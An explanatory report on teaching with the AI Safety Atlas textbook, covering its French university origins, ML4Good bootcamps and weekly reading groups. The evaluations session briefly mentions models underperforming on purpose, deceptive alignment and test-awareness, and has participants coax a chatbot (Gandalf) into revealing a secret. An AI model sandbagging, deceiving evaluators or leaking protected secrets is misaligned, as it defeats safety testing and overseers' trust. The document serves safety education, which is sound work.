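# Teaching with the AI Safety Atlas: ML4Good bootcamps, university courses and reading groups

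## The AI Safety Atlas and the French university course it came from

The AI Safety Atlas is a free online textbook on AI safety, the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety), a non-profit in Paris, publishes the book, which grew out of a course for master's students at two French universities. Residential bootcamps, weekly online courses and local reading groups now also use it as their reading.

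CeSIA was founded in March 2024. Its founding announcement described its mission as reducing AI risks through education and information, and listed four kinds of work: policy advice, technical research, public outreach and academic field-building (bringing people into a field and training them). Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's co-founder and executive director, had begun teaching the university course in 2022, while he led the AI safety unit at another French group, EffiSciences. CeSIA has since shifted its focus towards policy. Segerie's 2026 CV describes a team of seven with three tracks: French AI governance, the European Union's AI Act, and a campaign for international "red lines". The CV lists the Atlas and the course separately as continuing work.

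Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, divide the subject into nine chapters, each with a guiding question:

1. Capabilities: why might AI systems keep becoming more general and more capable?
2. Risks: what could go wrong if they do, through misuse, through misalignment (systems failing in ways nobody intended) or through wider effects on society?
3. Strategies: which measures might reduce those risks?
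4. Governance: how can companies, states and international agreements steer the technology?
5. Evaluations: how can anyone measure whether a system is safe?
6. Specification: why is it hard to tell an AI system what people want from it?
7. Generalization: why might a system end up pursuing goals its trainers never meant it to have?
8. Scalable Oversight: how can people supervise systems that outperform them?
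9. Interpretability: what is going on inside a model?

The first three chapters give an overview, and the other six go into depth. The authors consider Evaluations the start of the technical sequence. Markov Grey is the main author and also built the website. Jeanne Salle, who has taught the course at ENS Ulm, and Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, are contributing authors. Vincent Corruble, a professor at Sorbonne University, and Fabien Roger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, are advisers. By early 2025 the text was more than 600 pages long, according to the project's funding page on Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for money.

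The Atlas is free to read, but the licence matters more to teachers who want to cut or rewrite chapters. Ryan Kidd, an early donor, wrote under the book's first funding application on Manifund that the online version would be open source under the MIT License. That licence lets people copy, change and redistribute a work if they keep the licence notice. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, a page for people who want to run a course, also describes the textbook and its materials as open source but doesn't name the licence.

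### The Turing Seminar

The AI Safety Atlas came from the Turing Seminar, a course that CeSIA teaches at ENS Ulm in Paris and at ENS Paris-Saclay, two of France's most selective institutions. Salle and Segerie describe the early version at ENS Ulm as ten two-hour sessions. They took their outline from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum of outside readings on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Richard Ngo compiled that curriculum for a discussion course. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that spun out of a Cambridge student group, went on to run the course (the "BlueDot course" from here on).

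CeSIA lists the later, shorter version as seven two-hour sessions plus a project, within the MVA (*mathématiques, vision, apprentissage*) master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay. Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathematics, Vision, Learning* page describes the MVA as a second-year research master's with 180 places, run by ENS Paris-Saclay's mathematics department since 1996. Students enter after a first master's year in mathematics, computing or physics, or from the third year of an engineering school. Fourteen hours of class time goes further with them than it would with a general audience, which matters for teachers elsewhere who are considering the format.

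For students who applied in 2026, Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage* (MVA) lists the course as "Séminaire Turing - Sûreté et interprétabilité des IA à usage général" (safety and interpretability of general-purpose AI). It is taught in French in the first semester and has 12 hours of lectures, while CeSIA's seven sessions would take 14. Students earn 2.5 European credits, half of what most MVA courses carry. The course is labelled "Opening", as are short courses on regulating AI and on AI and the environment.

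The university's listing gives the seminar's assessment rule as "évaluation continue non intégrale", roughly "partly continuous assessment". The phrase is little help in working out how students are marked, because the listing also uses it for a deep-learning theory course where a final exam counts for 90% of the mark and for a course on 3D point clouds that students pass with a project. The seminar's entry has no session plan, marking scheme or teacher's name. CeSIA's mention of a project is the best public indication of what students have to produce, and the recorded lectures and the Atlas are more useful than the listing for reconstructing the syllabus.

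The course is "accredited" in the sense that it counts towards a degree, unlike the bootcamps and reading groups that use the same textbook. CeSIA's announcement called it the only accredited course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI and suggested, with a question mark, that it was also the first in continental Europe. On his CV, Segerie calls it the first such course in the European Union, without a question mark. People who teach the course made both statements.

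Segerie has been head teacher since 2022, and Salle and others have taught alongside him. About 100 students enrol each year, counting both ENS Ulm and the MVA, which has 180 places. CeSIA has published the lectures on YouTube in French, and Segerie also links to a playlist from a full day of introductory lectures at ENS Ulm. The Atlas is in English. In 2025 the Atlas project had volunteers for a French translation and was looking for money to pay professionals.

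Camille Berger, who co-led the seminar while the Atlas was still in development, wrote that the facilitation guide "did most of the heavy-lifting" by supplying intriguing and entertaining questions to put to the class. A facilitation guide is a session plan tied to a chapter, for someone who leads a discussion without lecturing. Berger also found the text clear and coherent, and said that Segerie actively sought students' feedback and revised in response. These comments deserve some weight because Berger taught with the guide. But Berger was in contact with Segerie during the course, and posted the comments among other endorsements on the Atlas's funding page while the project was asking for money. They describe a teacher's workload and don't show whether the students learned more.

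### From course notes to website

The book began as notes for the sessions. Salle and Segerie first publicly shared a part on interpretability for vision models, as a PDF with slides, and asked readers for corrections to what they called their first attempt at teaching material. Sections on reward misspecification, goal misgeneralization, oversight, language-model interpretability and governance were still in progress.

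Grey's summaries of the BlueDot course readings were another early inspiration for the textbook. While taking the course in 2022, he wrote a one-page summary of every paper and post on the syllabus, and the document circulated informally among discussion groups whose members had not finished the reading. The authors modelled the textbook's structure on the course and tried to make the text "plug-and-play" for its participants. Some independent groups in Germany and Russia began using the draft instead of the BlueDot readings before the authors had heard of the groups. ML4Good, the bootcamp programme that Segerie founded, tried out early versions on its participants.

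By the time of the first Manifund application, the text was becoming a book in its own right. The authors estimated that they were about halfway through and needed six more months. They planned ten chapters, including one on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals), with evaluations and governance at the end. The final order puts governance and evaluations before the technical problems and omits agent foundations. By 2025, agent foundations was only a possible extra chapter under the most expensive of four funding plans. Course leaders who want to teach decision theory or embedded agency need other material.

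Segerie announced the new name in a comment under that application. It was in use by October 2024, when CeSIA gave a two-hour tutorial at Sorbonne University on the first chapters of its "new textbook, The AI Safety Atlas". Around then the text moved to a website. The authors write and collect comments in Google Docs, then export the text to the site, so corrections can reach students quickly. Charts from the forecasting platform Metaculus update live inside the chapters, and technical terms have pop-up definitions from AI Safety Info, a question-and-answer site. CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS*, the current home page, describes a "learning ecosystem" of textbook, courses, guides and videos.

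### One continuous text or a list of links

Many AI safety courses follow the BlueDot model, in which an organiser picks the best existing papers and blog posts and assigns a few each week. The first application for the Atlas argued that this model fails beginners in several ways.

The readings assume background that newcomers lack. A student who starts a blog post written for researchers follows its links, finds more unfamiliar ideas there, and follows those links too, so one item on the syllabus can take an evening. The authors say their students complained about this.

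The vocabulary also shifts from one reading to the next. "Specification gaming", "reward hacking", "reward misspecification" and "proxy gaming" all concern systems that satisfy the stated objective but miss its purpose, and a student who meets the terms in four different papers cannot easily tell whether they name one problem or four. "Deceptive alignment" and "scheming" cause the same confusion. Because the field draws on philosophy, economics and machine learning, the same insight can also be stated in several ways. According to the authors, even working researchers who learned the field through such courses lose time to these confusions.

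Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's notes on the BlueDot course, lists each week's materials at between 80 and 110 minutes. Grey, who took part in five cohorts as a participant or facilitator, reports that students most often complained that they could not keep up or that the advertised times were far too low, and links the pace to dropout. A time estimate for the assigned reading would be too low for beginners because it leaves out the background they have to read to follow it. The Atlas was meant to address this with a one-page summary of each chapter and a one-paragraph summary of each section, with proofs and algorithms in appendices.

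The Atlas team bases its approach on an economic argument from Chris Olah and Shan Carter's 2017 essay on "research debt". Writing an explanation takes the same effort whether ten people read it or ten thousand, but every reader has to work through a bad one afresh. The team's own figures allow a rough check of this argument. It estimates that bringing one section up to its current standard takes at least 20 hours, and each chapter has three to five sections, so revising all nine chapters would take 540 to 900 hours or more. The team counted about 400 students in 2025, so each would have to save between 1.4 and 2.3 hours to offset the time spent on one full revision. That seems quite achievable over a whole course, though the team reports no measurement of the time saved, and the field moves so fast that the revision soon has to be done again.

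The application reports that students who could choose between the linked readings and the single text "overwhelmingly" chose the text. It gives no numbers for that comparison, and students might well choose the easier option whichever one taught them more. Anyone who has tried to learn a technical field from its blog posts will recognise the problem of nested prerequisites, but the evidence that the single text solves it is less convincing.

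A single text still has prerequisites, but they are other chapters of the same book. The Specification chapter builds on a concept from the Risks chapter, and the Generalization chapter relies on a distinction, set up in Risks and Evaluations, between what a system can do and what it tends to do. The authors hope that single chapters will work alone, for instance Interpretability as preparation for a specialised programme. A group that starts there still has some gaps to fill, but it knows which chapters cover them.

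Students who read original papers see how researchers argue and where they hedge, and get practice at reading papers, which anyone heading for research will need. Summaries can also leave out important details. Alejandro Acelas, who was planning a machine-learning bootcamp, described two such omissions in a comment on the 2025 funding page, after watching a talk based on the Risks chapter. The talk cited a study in which language models took students through the steps of ordering a deadly pathogen, but did not mention that the models' plans contained critical errors. It also described students obtaining the 1918 influenza virus without saying that a leading expert had advised them on how to get past the suppliers' screening. Both omissions made the danger look greater than the studies did, and a student who had only heard the talk could not have noticed. Acelas still liked the talk overall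 and would rather have it at a bootcamp than not. The written Atlas cites its sources throughout, so a facilitator can guard against such omissions by assigning one cited paper alongside each chapter.

Courses built on linked readings also manage the reading load in other ways. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, assigns no work outside its weekly meetings. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course gives a time for each unit, such as 50 minutes on training data and an hour and 40 minutes on evaluations. It also lets students pick one of four AI companies when they look at how developers test for safety, and members who each studied a different company can compare them when the group meets. Reading load alone is therefore a weak reason to switch to the Atlas. Consistent terms and visible connections between topics are better reasons, because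 an organiser cannot get those by trimming a reading list.

### The Atlas beside BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety's textbook

The authors' view of BlueDot has softened. In their first application, they hoped BlueDot would adopt their book as its course text, and noted that many university groups copied BlueDot's syllabus, so an improvement there would spread to all of them. By 2025 they wrote that BlueDot does a great job of selecting existing explanations and building a learning experience around them, while the Atlas provides new explanations that any course can build on.

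The closer rival is another free textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), by Dan Hendrycks. He directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American organisation unconnected with CeSIA. The book treats safety as a problem for society as well as for machine learning, and draws on engineering and economics. It came out with an online course and is also available in print and as an audiobook.

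The Atlas presents itself and Hendrycks's CAIS textbook as complementary. It credits the CAIS text with a strong grounding in safety engineering, collective action problems and complex systems, and says that it goes deeper itself into particular technical problems and their proposed solutions. For example, it says that CAIS covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in a single subsection, while the Atlas gives each a chapter. This slightly overstates the Atlas's coverage, since it has chapters on evaluations and interpretability but none on monitoring. The CAIS text also gives more attention to systems theory and multi-agent problems, which were still on the Atlas's list of possible future chapters in 2025. The Atlas is better suited to machine-learning students like those in the MVA. A mixed class interested in institutions and incentives may be better off starting with Hendrycks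 and adding the Atlas's chapters on evaluations and governance.

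## How ML4Good bootcamps use the Atlas

ML4Good runs free residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI safety. A camp lasts little more than a week and combines lectures, coding, discussion and career advice, so participants have no time to read a 600-page textbook once they arrive. They have to read the parts they need at home or hear the material in a talk.

### Applying

ML4Good (2026) offers two tracks, each eight days long with about 20 participants. The technical track is for people with some technical background who want a safety job that requires it. The governance and strategy track is for people who want to work in policy, strategy, operations, media or field-building. Tuition, meals and accommodation are free, and participants pay for their own travel unless they need help. Applicants should already have started learning about AI safety, for example through a BlueDot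 or university course, student group events, or a lot of reading.

Summer 2026 applicants spent 30 to 45 minutes on ML4Good's form. Staff rejected answers written by AI. Applicants had to choose a camp in their own region, which limits travel and helps build local communities. In 2025, a round typically attracted 130 to 150 applications. Staff interviewed about 40 people and accepted about 20, or roughly one applicant in seven.

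The interview takes about 15 minutes and has three or four questions. ML4Good introduced it after language models made written applications harder to judge. Staff give more weight to motivation and plans than to technical background, so they have picked people who already meant to work in the field. This limits how much of what alumni do next can be credited to the camps.

### Fitting the book into 10 to 20 hours

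Participants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation. An estimate for the 2023 text put each chapter at one to two hours, so the Atlas's nine chapters would take 9 to 18 hours. A fast reader could finish the book within 10 hours, but a slow reader would need most of the 20. The book has also grown since that estimate. At two minutes a page, 600 pages take 20 hours.

A technical camp needs some of those hours for coding practice, so the organiser probably has to cut about two thirds of the book. *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, a participant's account, describes one way to do this. The Atlas was the camp's "main book", and everyone had to read the first three chapters (Capabilities, Risks and Strategies) beforehand. At the 2023 rate, those chapters take three to six hours, which leaves four to seven hours out of 10 for Python and PyTorch, the programming library that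 the exercises use.

The preparation leaves out the other six chapters, so the camp's sessions have to cover anything the organiser wants to keep from them. Cutting the later chapters makes sense because some of them depend on the first three. A governance camp could add the Governance chapter, which takes another hour or two. A technical camp might do better with Evaluations, which also prepares people for the chapter on generalization. Participants who have taken the BlueDot course could read the one-page summaries of the opening chapters and spend the time they save on a later chapter.

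A participant in the September 2024 UK camp wanted organisers to check whether people had done the preparation, and wanted that preparation to include less theory and more practical PyTorch. Assigning more of the Atlas would add theory instead. Teachers could at least use a short coding task, due before arrival, to find out who needs help.

### The residential days

At that camp, a typical day ran from 9 a.m. to 7.30 p.m. It opened with two hours of lectures, usually one technical and one conceptual. Participants then worked alone or in pairs to apply the lectures in notebooks, which mix explanation with code that people can edit and run. After lunch came another lecture and a 90-minute workshop. The last two and a half hours went to discussions, questions for the teaching assistants, events and feedback on the day. Days at the UK camp that spring had run until 9 p.m., and one participant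 found that the later sessions often became less productive.

The first camps had much more coding. *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, describes two ten-day French camps with 36 participants in total. Early in each camp, participants coded for about seven hours a day. They started with the basics of PyTorch and went on to build a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. In the evenings they heard research talks and a summary of the AGI Safety Fundamentals readings.

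By 2024 the balance between technical and non-technical content had shifted. *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant's account of a German camp, describes a roughly even split. The participant kept asking for more technical content. A 2026 camp in Lyon was more conceptual than technical, and a participant with no machine-learning background could follow an explanation of transformers without expecting to build one.

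Some of this shift comes from the governance track. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* advertised a ten-day camp in July 2025 that required no technical knowledge. Segerie, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Charbel Raphael, explained that the new version was no longer aimed at would-be researchers. ML4Good still planned to take about 40% of the governance curriculum from its technical camps. According to its application form for 2027 teachers, some teachers from each track also work at the other track's camps.

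Less coding leaves more time for the subjects the Atlas covers and for events too recent for a textbook. In Lyon, participants discussed the US government's December 2025 order on state AI laws and a case study of Mythos, an Anthropic model with serious offensive cyber capabilities.

ML4Good has also tried a shorter format for people who don't plan to change careers. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day seminar ML4Good ran with EquiStamp in East Sussex for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals. The teachers connected each stage of building an AI system, from training to safeguards, with a decision participants face at work, such as what to buy or whether to believe a vendor's safety claims.

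### What the notebooks add to the book

The camps use the Atlas as reading material and as a basis for talks, while ML4Good provides the coding exercises, workshops and mentoring. ML4Good publishes its notebooks and says they draw on two technical programmes: MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp by the research group Redwood Research, and ARENA, which trains research engineers. Several exercises come in a normal and a hard version, so a teacher can set both for a mixed-ability class.

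Three of the exercises show how this work differs from reading a chapter.

**Building a transformer.** Participants write GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch. The model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Its attention layers let each piece draw on information from earlier pieces, and its final layer assigns a probability to every possible next piece. After the exercise, participants know what the systems in the Capabilities chapter are made of.

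**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards a high value of

predicted preference − β × distance from the original model

where β sets how strongly the training discourages change. If β is too small, the language model can drift towards odd text that the second model happens to score highly. Someone who runs RLHF with different values of β can see the problem from the Specification chapter in the output.

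Participants look for induction heads in a language model, using one of the research methods that the Interpretability chapter surveys. Attention heads are small units that determine which earlier text the model draws on. An induction head is one that continues patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and "Ada" appears again, the head helps the model predict "Lovelace". Researchers usually look for these heads by giving the model a random sequence twice and checking which heads, during the second pass, attend to whatever followed the current item the first time.

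*Reflections on ML4Good* concludes that nobody becomes "even remotely competent" in technical AI safety in ten days. But someone who has built a transformer will probably find the later chapters of the Atlas much easier, which is a reason to assign them after the camp.

### The project and the career plan

Each camp ends with a project that participants choose themselves. ML4Good set aside two and a half days for it in Colombia in 2025, after an afternoon of literature review. In Singapore, participants had about ten hours over two days. Some worked on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), on whether models notice that they are being tested, or on the interpretability of speech models. Many others worked together on ways to hold one another to their plans after the camp.

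In Singapore, participants also discussed their career plans in pairs and got feedback from the instructors. The organisers have treated career planning as central from the start. Dana and colleagues kept their camp shorter than MLAB because they thought most of its impact came from getting people started in AI safety rather than from teaching them a lot of machine learning. A camp could therefore succeed by ML4Good's standards even if participants remembered little of the Atlas, so finding out whether it taught them anything would require a separate test.

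After a bootcamp, ML4Good offers little follow-up beyond occasional meetups and updates. Dana and colleagues tried remote study groups, mostly for people who had been to a camp, and reported that the groups soon stopped meeting. They recommended that anyone trying again use a weekly reading plan and provide mentoring at least every three weeks. The six chapters that don't fit into the preparation would suit such a plan well.

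### From a French project to an international organisation

ML4Good began in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, which helped groups elsewhere copy the camp by sending them teachers, notebooks and advice. ML4Good later became a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, paid for two UK camps through another organisation, Dandelion Labs. A later grant, listed as Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good*, went to ML4Good directly. In 2025 ML4Good planned 12 camps with two full-time staff, and hired teachers and assistants as contractors.

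A camp cost about €30,000 on average in 2025, or €1,500 per person for 20 participants. The first French camps cost about €900 per person. Staff are the largest expense, followed by the venue. In ML4Good's experience, two experienced teaching assistants can manage 20 participants, but two new ones would struggle.

The table gives the earliest date for each country found in ML4Good's announcements, the account by Dana and colleagues, and participants' reports. The 2026 dates come from ML4Good's advance announcements.

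| Country | Earliest date | Details |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2022 | First ML4Good camp |
| Switzerland | February 2023 | Run by a Lausanne group that grew out of the first French camp |
| Germany | 2023 | In preparation by the middle of the year |
| UK | March 2024 | Held in Blackpool |
| Brazil | By early 2025 | First camp in South America |
| Colombia | April 2025 | Run with AI Safety Colombia |
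| Italy | By May 2025 | Named in the announcement of the first governance camp |
| Singapore | September 2025 | First camp in Asia, with 14 participants |
| South Africa | April 2026 | Both tracks in the same week |
| Canada | June 2026 | CeSIA lists a first Canadian camp as completed, without a date |

### How many camps have used the Atlas?

CeSIA's list of courses "using Atlas materials" includes ML4Good's camps, but it seems to cover courses that used either the Atlas or material that later went into it. It includes "the very first ML4Good bootcamp", which can't have used the book because it took place in 2022, and Dana and colleagues wrote in mid-2023 that they were still creating a textbook. Their camps taught material from MLAB and AGI Safety Fundamentals. The list also calls one camp the first in South America and another the first in Latin America, so its details may not be reliable.

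Participants' reports are better evidence of what people had to read. Of five reports on camps held between 2024 and 2026, only the one from Singapore mentions the Atlas. Its author had the impression that the teachers had organised the course around the first three chapters. The other four reports cover the camps in the UK in March and September 2024, Germany in 2024 and Lyon in 2026.

The lack of any mention of the Atlas in the 2024 camp reports is only weak evidence that the camps didn't use it. Both UK camps took place before the first recorded use of the name "AI Safety Atlas", in October 2024, and ML4Good had tried out early drafts on participants. The reports also list topics far more often than readings. In the March camp, the conceptual sessions covered capabilities, risks and safety agendas, much like the opening chapters of the Atlas. But Segerie founded ML4Good and also helped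 to write the book, so the two could easily share an outline even if the camp didn't use the book. The lack of a mention in the Lyon report is slightly stronger evidence, because the Atlas was well established by then.

Several camps have probably used chapters or drafts, but only the Singapore report shows that participants had to read the finished book. CeSIA's figure of 250 ML4Good students a year is close to the total attendance at 12 camps of 20 people, so it seems to count everyone who attended. A funder who wants to know how many of them read the Atlas could ask ML4Good for each camp's preparation list.

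Participants can also get the book's content without knowing it, when a teacher gives a talk based on a chapter. For example, Alejandro Acelas wanted a talk on the Risks chapter at a bootcamp, even though the chapter's account of two biology studies has gaps. Participants would struggle to catch such omissions, because they hear several lectures a day and have little time to look up the studies. The teacher has to read the cited papers beforehand and add the missing facts to the slides.

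## Running a weekly course or reading group with the Atlas

Participants in a weekly course have several days to read each chapter, so they can get through much more of the Atlas than people preparing for a bootcamp. The organiser has to decide how many weeks the course will run, which chapters to leave out and who will lead the discussions.

### Length and chapters

Eight weeks is the most common course length. AI Safety Collab, a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), runs online courses jointly for many local groups. In August 2025 it began an eight-week course followed by an optional four-week project. Participants in the technical track read the Atlas, while those in the governance track read BlueDot's material. CeSIA lists groups in London, Hungary, Norway and India that use the same format. A group in Gothenburg ran a 12-week course using early drafts of the Atlas and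 later shortened it to eight weeks.

The Collab's next Atlas course was half as long. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) announced an orientation week and four weeks of discussion.

| Course | Length | Size | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Collab, August to October 2025 | 8 weeks, plus an optional 4-week project | Many local groups | Atlas (technical track) or BlueDot (governance track) |
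| AI Safety Collab, January to March 2026 | Orientation week, then 4 weeks | Groups of 5 to 10 | "Atlas Fundamentals" |
| University of British Columbia (UBC), Vancouver | 7 weeks | 30 to 50 students per cohort | Atlas |
| AI Safety UAE, Dubai, from February 2026 | 8 weeks, in person | At most 10 | Atlas |

At one chapter a week, an eight-week course has to drop or combine one of the nine chapters, a seven-week course two, and a four-week course five. In a technical course, Governance is the obvious one to drop. Interpretability could go next because no later chapter builds on it, though machine-learning students may be keenest on it. Specification should stay if the group wants to read Generalization or Scalable Oversight, since it prepares readers for both.

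The chapters for a four-week course are much the same as for bootcamp preparation: the first three, plus Governance for a mixed group or Evaluations for a technical one.

The chapters also differ in length. The website gives a reading time of 119 minutes for Governance. Evaluations has more than 70 pages and would take almost two and a half hours at two minutes a page. Grey and Segerie (2025) also published it as a standalone paper, *Safety by Measurement*. An organiser could assign only the introduction and the parts on evaluated properties, techniques, model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them), audits and limitations. Those come to about 25 pages, or 50 minutes, and cover most of the topics in the session below. MIT AI Alignment's reading group, which assigns no reading outside its meetings, would have to cut much more.

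### Groups and facilitators

The Collab limits each group to ten people, and AI Safety UAE's *Literacy Working Group* set the same limit for the free Saturday morning course it advertised in Dubai. In a 25-minute discussion, each person gets two and a half minutes in a group of ten, or five minutes in a group of five. But a group of five shrinks to three if two people are away, so seven or eight seems a good number to enrol.

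A cohort the size of UBC's would need three to five groups of ten, each with its own facilitator. The UBC club doesn't use the Atlas for everything. For a meeting on scalable oversight in its separate paper-reading group, UBC AI Safety Club's *F2025* (2025) recommended a short BlueDot primer, although the Atlas has a whole chapter on the subject. A short primer is probably better for a single meeting that anyone can join.

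Finding facilitators is likely to be harder than finding a room. The Collab trained its facilitators for the winter 2026 course but couldn't pay them. In its 2025 funding request on Manifund, CeSIA assumed that a facilitator would work five hours a week for ten weeks at €25 an hour, which comes to €1,250. It gave the total for five facilitators as €12,000, although by those figures it should be €6,250, and didn't explain the difference. An organiser who relies on volunteers should tell them that they may need several hours a week to read the chapter, prepare and lead the session.

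Groups that join AI Safety Collab can leave most of the administration to its staff. For the winter course, the Collab handled applications, scheduling and the online infrastructure, while local organisers advertised the course and looked for facilitators. The Collab estimated that organisers would spend 2 to 10 hours a week on this before applications closed and at most 3 hours a week afterwards, depending on whether they also led a group. In both rounds, applications closed about two weeks before the course began. A group working alone needs at least that long to sort people by time zone and availability.

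### Does the Collab still use the Atlas?

The Collab doesn't seem to have run an Atlas course since the winter one ended on 1 March 2026. AI Safety Collab's *AIS Collab is piloting an AGI preparedness course* (2026) introduced a different programme, the Better Futures Fellowship. Participants spend five weeks in discussions based on Forethought Institute research on how to make the future go well if humanity survives, then four weeks on a project. According to AI Safety Collab's *Applications open*, the fellowship runs from 31 August to 1 November 2026, and applicants must have a relevant background.

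While applications were open in summer 2026, the Collab's page advertised only the Better Futures Fellowship and didn't mention the Atlas. CeSIA still lists the Collab's eight-week Atlas course as active, but the list has no dates and may be out of date. The Collab could bring the course back, so a local group that wants the Collab to handle administration should ask first. Otherwise, the group can run the course itself with CeSIA's public guides.

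### A 90-minute session on evaluations

*Week 5* is a facilitation guide for the Evaluations chapter. It comes as a shared document that participants fill in during the session, which makes it easy to use online.

**Welcome, feedback and goals (15 minutes).** In the first ten minutes, people arrive and each take 30 seconds to a minute to say how they are and whether they have a goal for the session, such as speaking more or less. With ten people, this can take the whole ten minutes. The facilitator then takes two minutes to discuss feedback from the previous week and name something to try differently. The last three minutes cover the learning goals, which include explaining the main types of evaluation and discussing their limits.

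**Questions on the reading (15 minutes).** Participants spend three minutes writing down what they didn't understand, and the group spends 12 minutes answering. The guide supplies example questions in case nobody has one. One is about the difference between capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do. A model may be able to write malicious code but never do so unless someone asks. The group needs to understand this difference before the debate, or people may argue about different things.

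**Votes on disputed statements (30 minutes).** Participants first have two minutes to add their own statements. Someone then reads a statement aloud, and everyone picks a position in a column under their name. They discuss the statement once everyone has voted. If they mostly agree, they go on to the next one.

One of the statements is "Red team evaluations provide false confidence in AI safety measures." Someone who agrees could cite Grey and Segerie's point that a test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it's absent. The model might even be underperforming on purpose. Someone who disagrees could reply that a red team's successes are still solid evidence, and that the false confidence comes from people reading too much into a test that found nothing. The two may find that they agree about red-teaming but disagree about how companies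 use the results.

An open discussion might never get that far, because the first confident speaker can set the direction and others may keep quiet. With a vote, the facilitator can see who disagrees, including people who haven't spoken. It works best if everyone votes at the same moment, because late voters can see earlier votes in the shared document. People can also vote the same way for different reasons, so even after a unanimous vote it's worth asking two people to explain their choice before moving on.

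The guide has nine prepared items for 25 minutes of discussion, which leaves less than three minutes for each. The facilitator should choose three or four beforehand and skip any whose answer is clear from the reading. For example, few people who have read the chapter will think current methods are good enough to detect deceptive alignment, so that statement probably won't prompt much debate. "Independent evaluation organizations should have mandatory access to frontier AI models" is more promising, because people can accept everything in the chapter and still disagree about it.

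**A practical game (25 minutes).** Participants play Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, in which they try to get a chatbot to reveal a secret. This gives them first-hand experience of red-teaming and requires no programming. The facilitator could repeat the vote on red-teaming afterwards to see whether the game changed anyone's mind.

**Wrap-up (5 minutes).** Each participant names something they learned and writes down a next action, with a time, a place and a first step. The facilitator uses the final minute for announcements and shares a feedback form.

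The guide is unsigned. Its writer calls the textbook's authors "they", so was probably not one of them, and was perhaps a facilitator. The writer also tells participants that they can switch groups if a week doesn't suit them, which suggests a course with several groups running in parallel.

The guide also needs editing before anyone uses it:

- The headings of items 13 and 14 are the wrong way round. "AI Model Registries" stands above a statement about the gap between testing and deployment, and "The generalization gap" stands above a question about checking compliance without exposing companies' secrets.
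- Item 14 is an open "how" question, so nobody can vote for or against it.
- A line above the statements says that they are about corporate, national and international governance, which belongs to the previous chapter.
- The numbering jumps from 8 to 11.
- The feedback link uses the old name "AISF textbook".
- The closing announcement promises that the course will get more technical next week, although the Atlas's authors count Evaluations as the first technical chapter.

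Most of these mistakes look like leftovers from an earlier week's guide. They take a few minutes to fix, but the governance line and the swapped headings would confuse participants. BlueDot's *Template Session Plans* (2024) advises facilitators to copy activities into their group's document just before each session, because BlueDot staff keep improving them. Atlas facilitators could also copy late, but should leave time to check the text.

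### Exercises in the book and what facilitators lack

The online chapters have interactive charts, embedded prediction markets and video lectures. A facilitator can build a short exercise around any of these. For example, participants could write down a forecast before they open a prediction market, then explain any difference between their forecast and the market's.

The AI Safety Atlas home page also advertises "interactive exercises" and discussion guides. The discussion questions are in the facilitation guides, so someone who opens only the textbook may miss them. CeSIA doesn't mention quizzes in its descriptions of the book, and in 2025 it was still seeking money to develop assessment tools. In the meantime, a facilitator can turn the guides' example questions into a quiz, which would also show who hasn't done the reading. For example, participants could name from memory the three properties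 that the Evaluations chapter covers (capabilities, propensities and control) and give an example of each.

CeSIA's funding request cites a 2024 retrospective by facilitators from 13 university groups, who asked for discussion guides, PDFs and printed copies. CeSIA has guides, though the state of the week 5 guide suggests they need more work, and at least two chapters are available as PDFs. Printed copies appeared only in the most expensive of its four funding plans. Students wanted more links between concepts and more visual explanations. Facilitators can supply some of the links by opening each session with a question about the previous chapter.

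### The certificate

Participants can earn a certificate with the names of CeSIA and the Atlas on it, which they can add to LinkedIn. They usually need to attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the textbook, take part in discussions, and submit a final project or an equivalent contribution. Each course provider can set its own rules.

The 80% rule is stricter for short courses:

- **Eight sessions:** 80% is 6.4, so participants must attend seven.
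- **Seven sessions:** 80% is 5.6, so they must attend six.
- **Four sessions:** 80% is 3.2, so they must attend all four.

Someone who misses one session of a four-week course through illness would therefore not get the certificate. If the orientation counts as a fifth session, participants need to attend only four of the five. Organisers should decide before the course starts whether it counts.

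They should also decide what counts as an equivalent contribution. The project phase of the Collab's 2025 course was optional, so participants who skipped it would have needed another way to meet the usual condition. For a short course, a two-page critique of one chapter's argument or leading one discussion would be reasonable. If the course covers only four of the nine chapters, they should define "reading the textbook" too.

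### Reading the book alone

Someone reading alone can take the chapters in order, one a week, and finish in nine weeks. *Self study*, a directory of courses, lists the Atlas beside Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Short Course, which lasts 75 minutes and comes with exercises and a workbook. The short course would be a good way for readers to find out whether the subject interests them enough to spend nine weeks on it.

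Someone reading alone can also use the facilitation guides. After each chapter, they could answer the example questions from memory, take a position on three statements, and then write the best argument for the other side. They can also play Gandalf alone. Planning a time and place for the next step is at least as useful without a group.

Some chapters have audio versions, but these aren't a safe substitute for the text. The Governance audio is AI-generated, and CeSIA lists its known errors, including a passage that confuses today's most advanced AI with AI that transforms the world.

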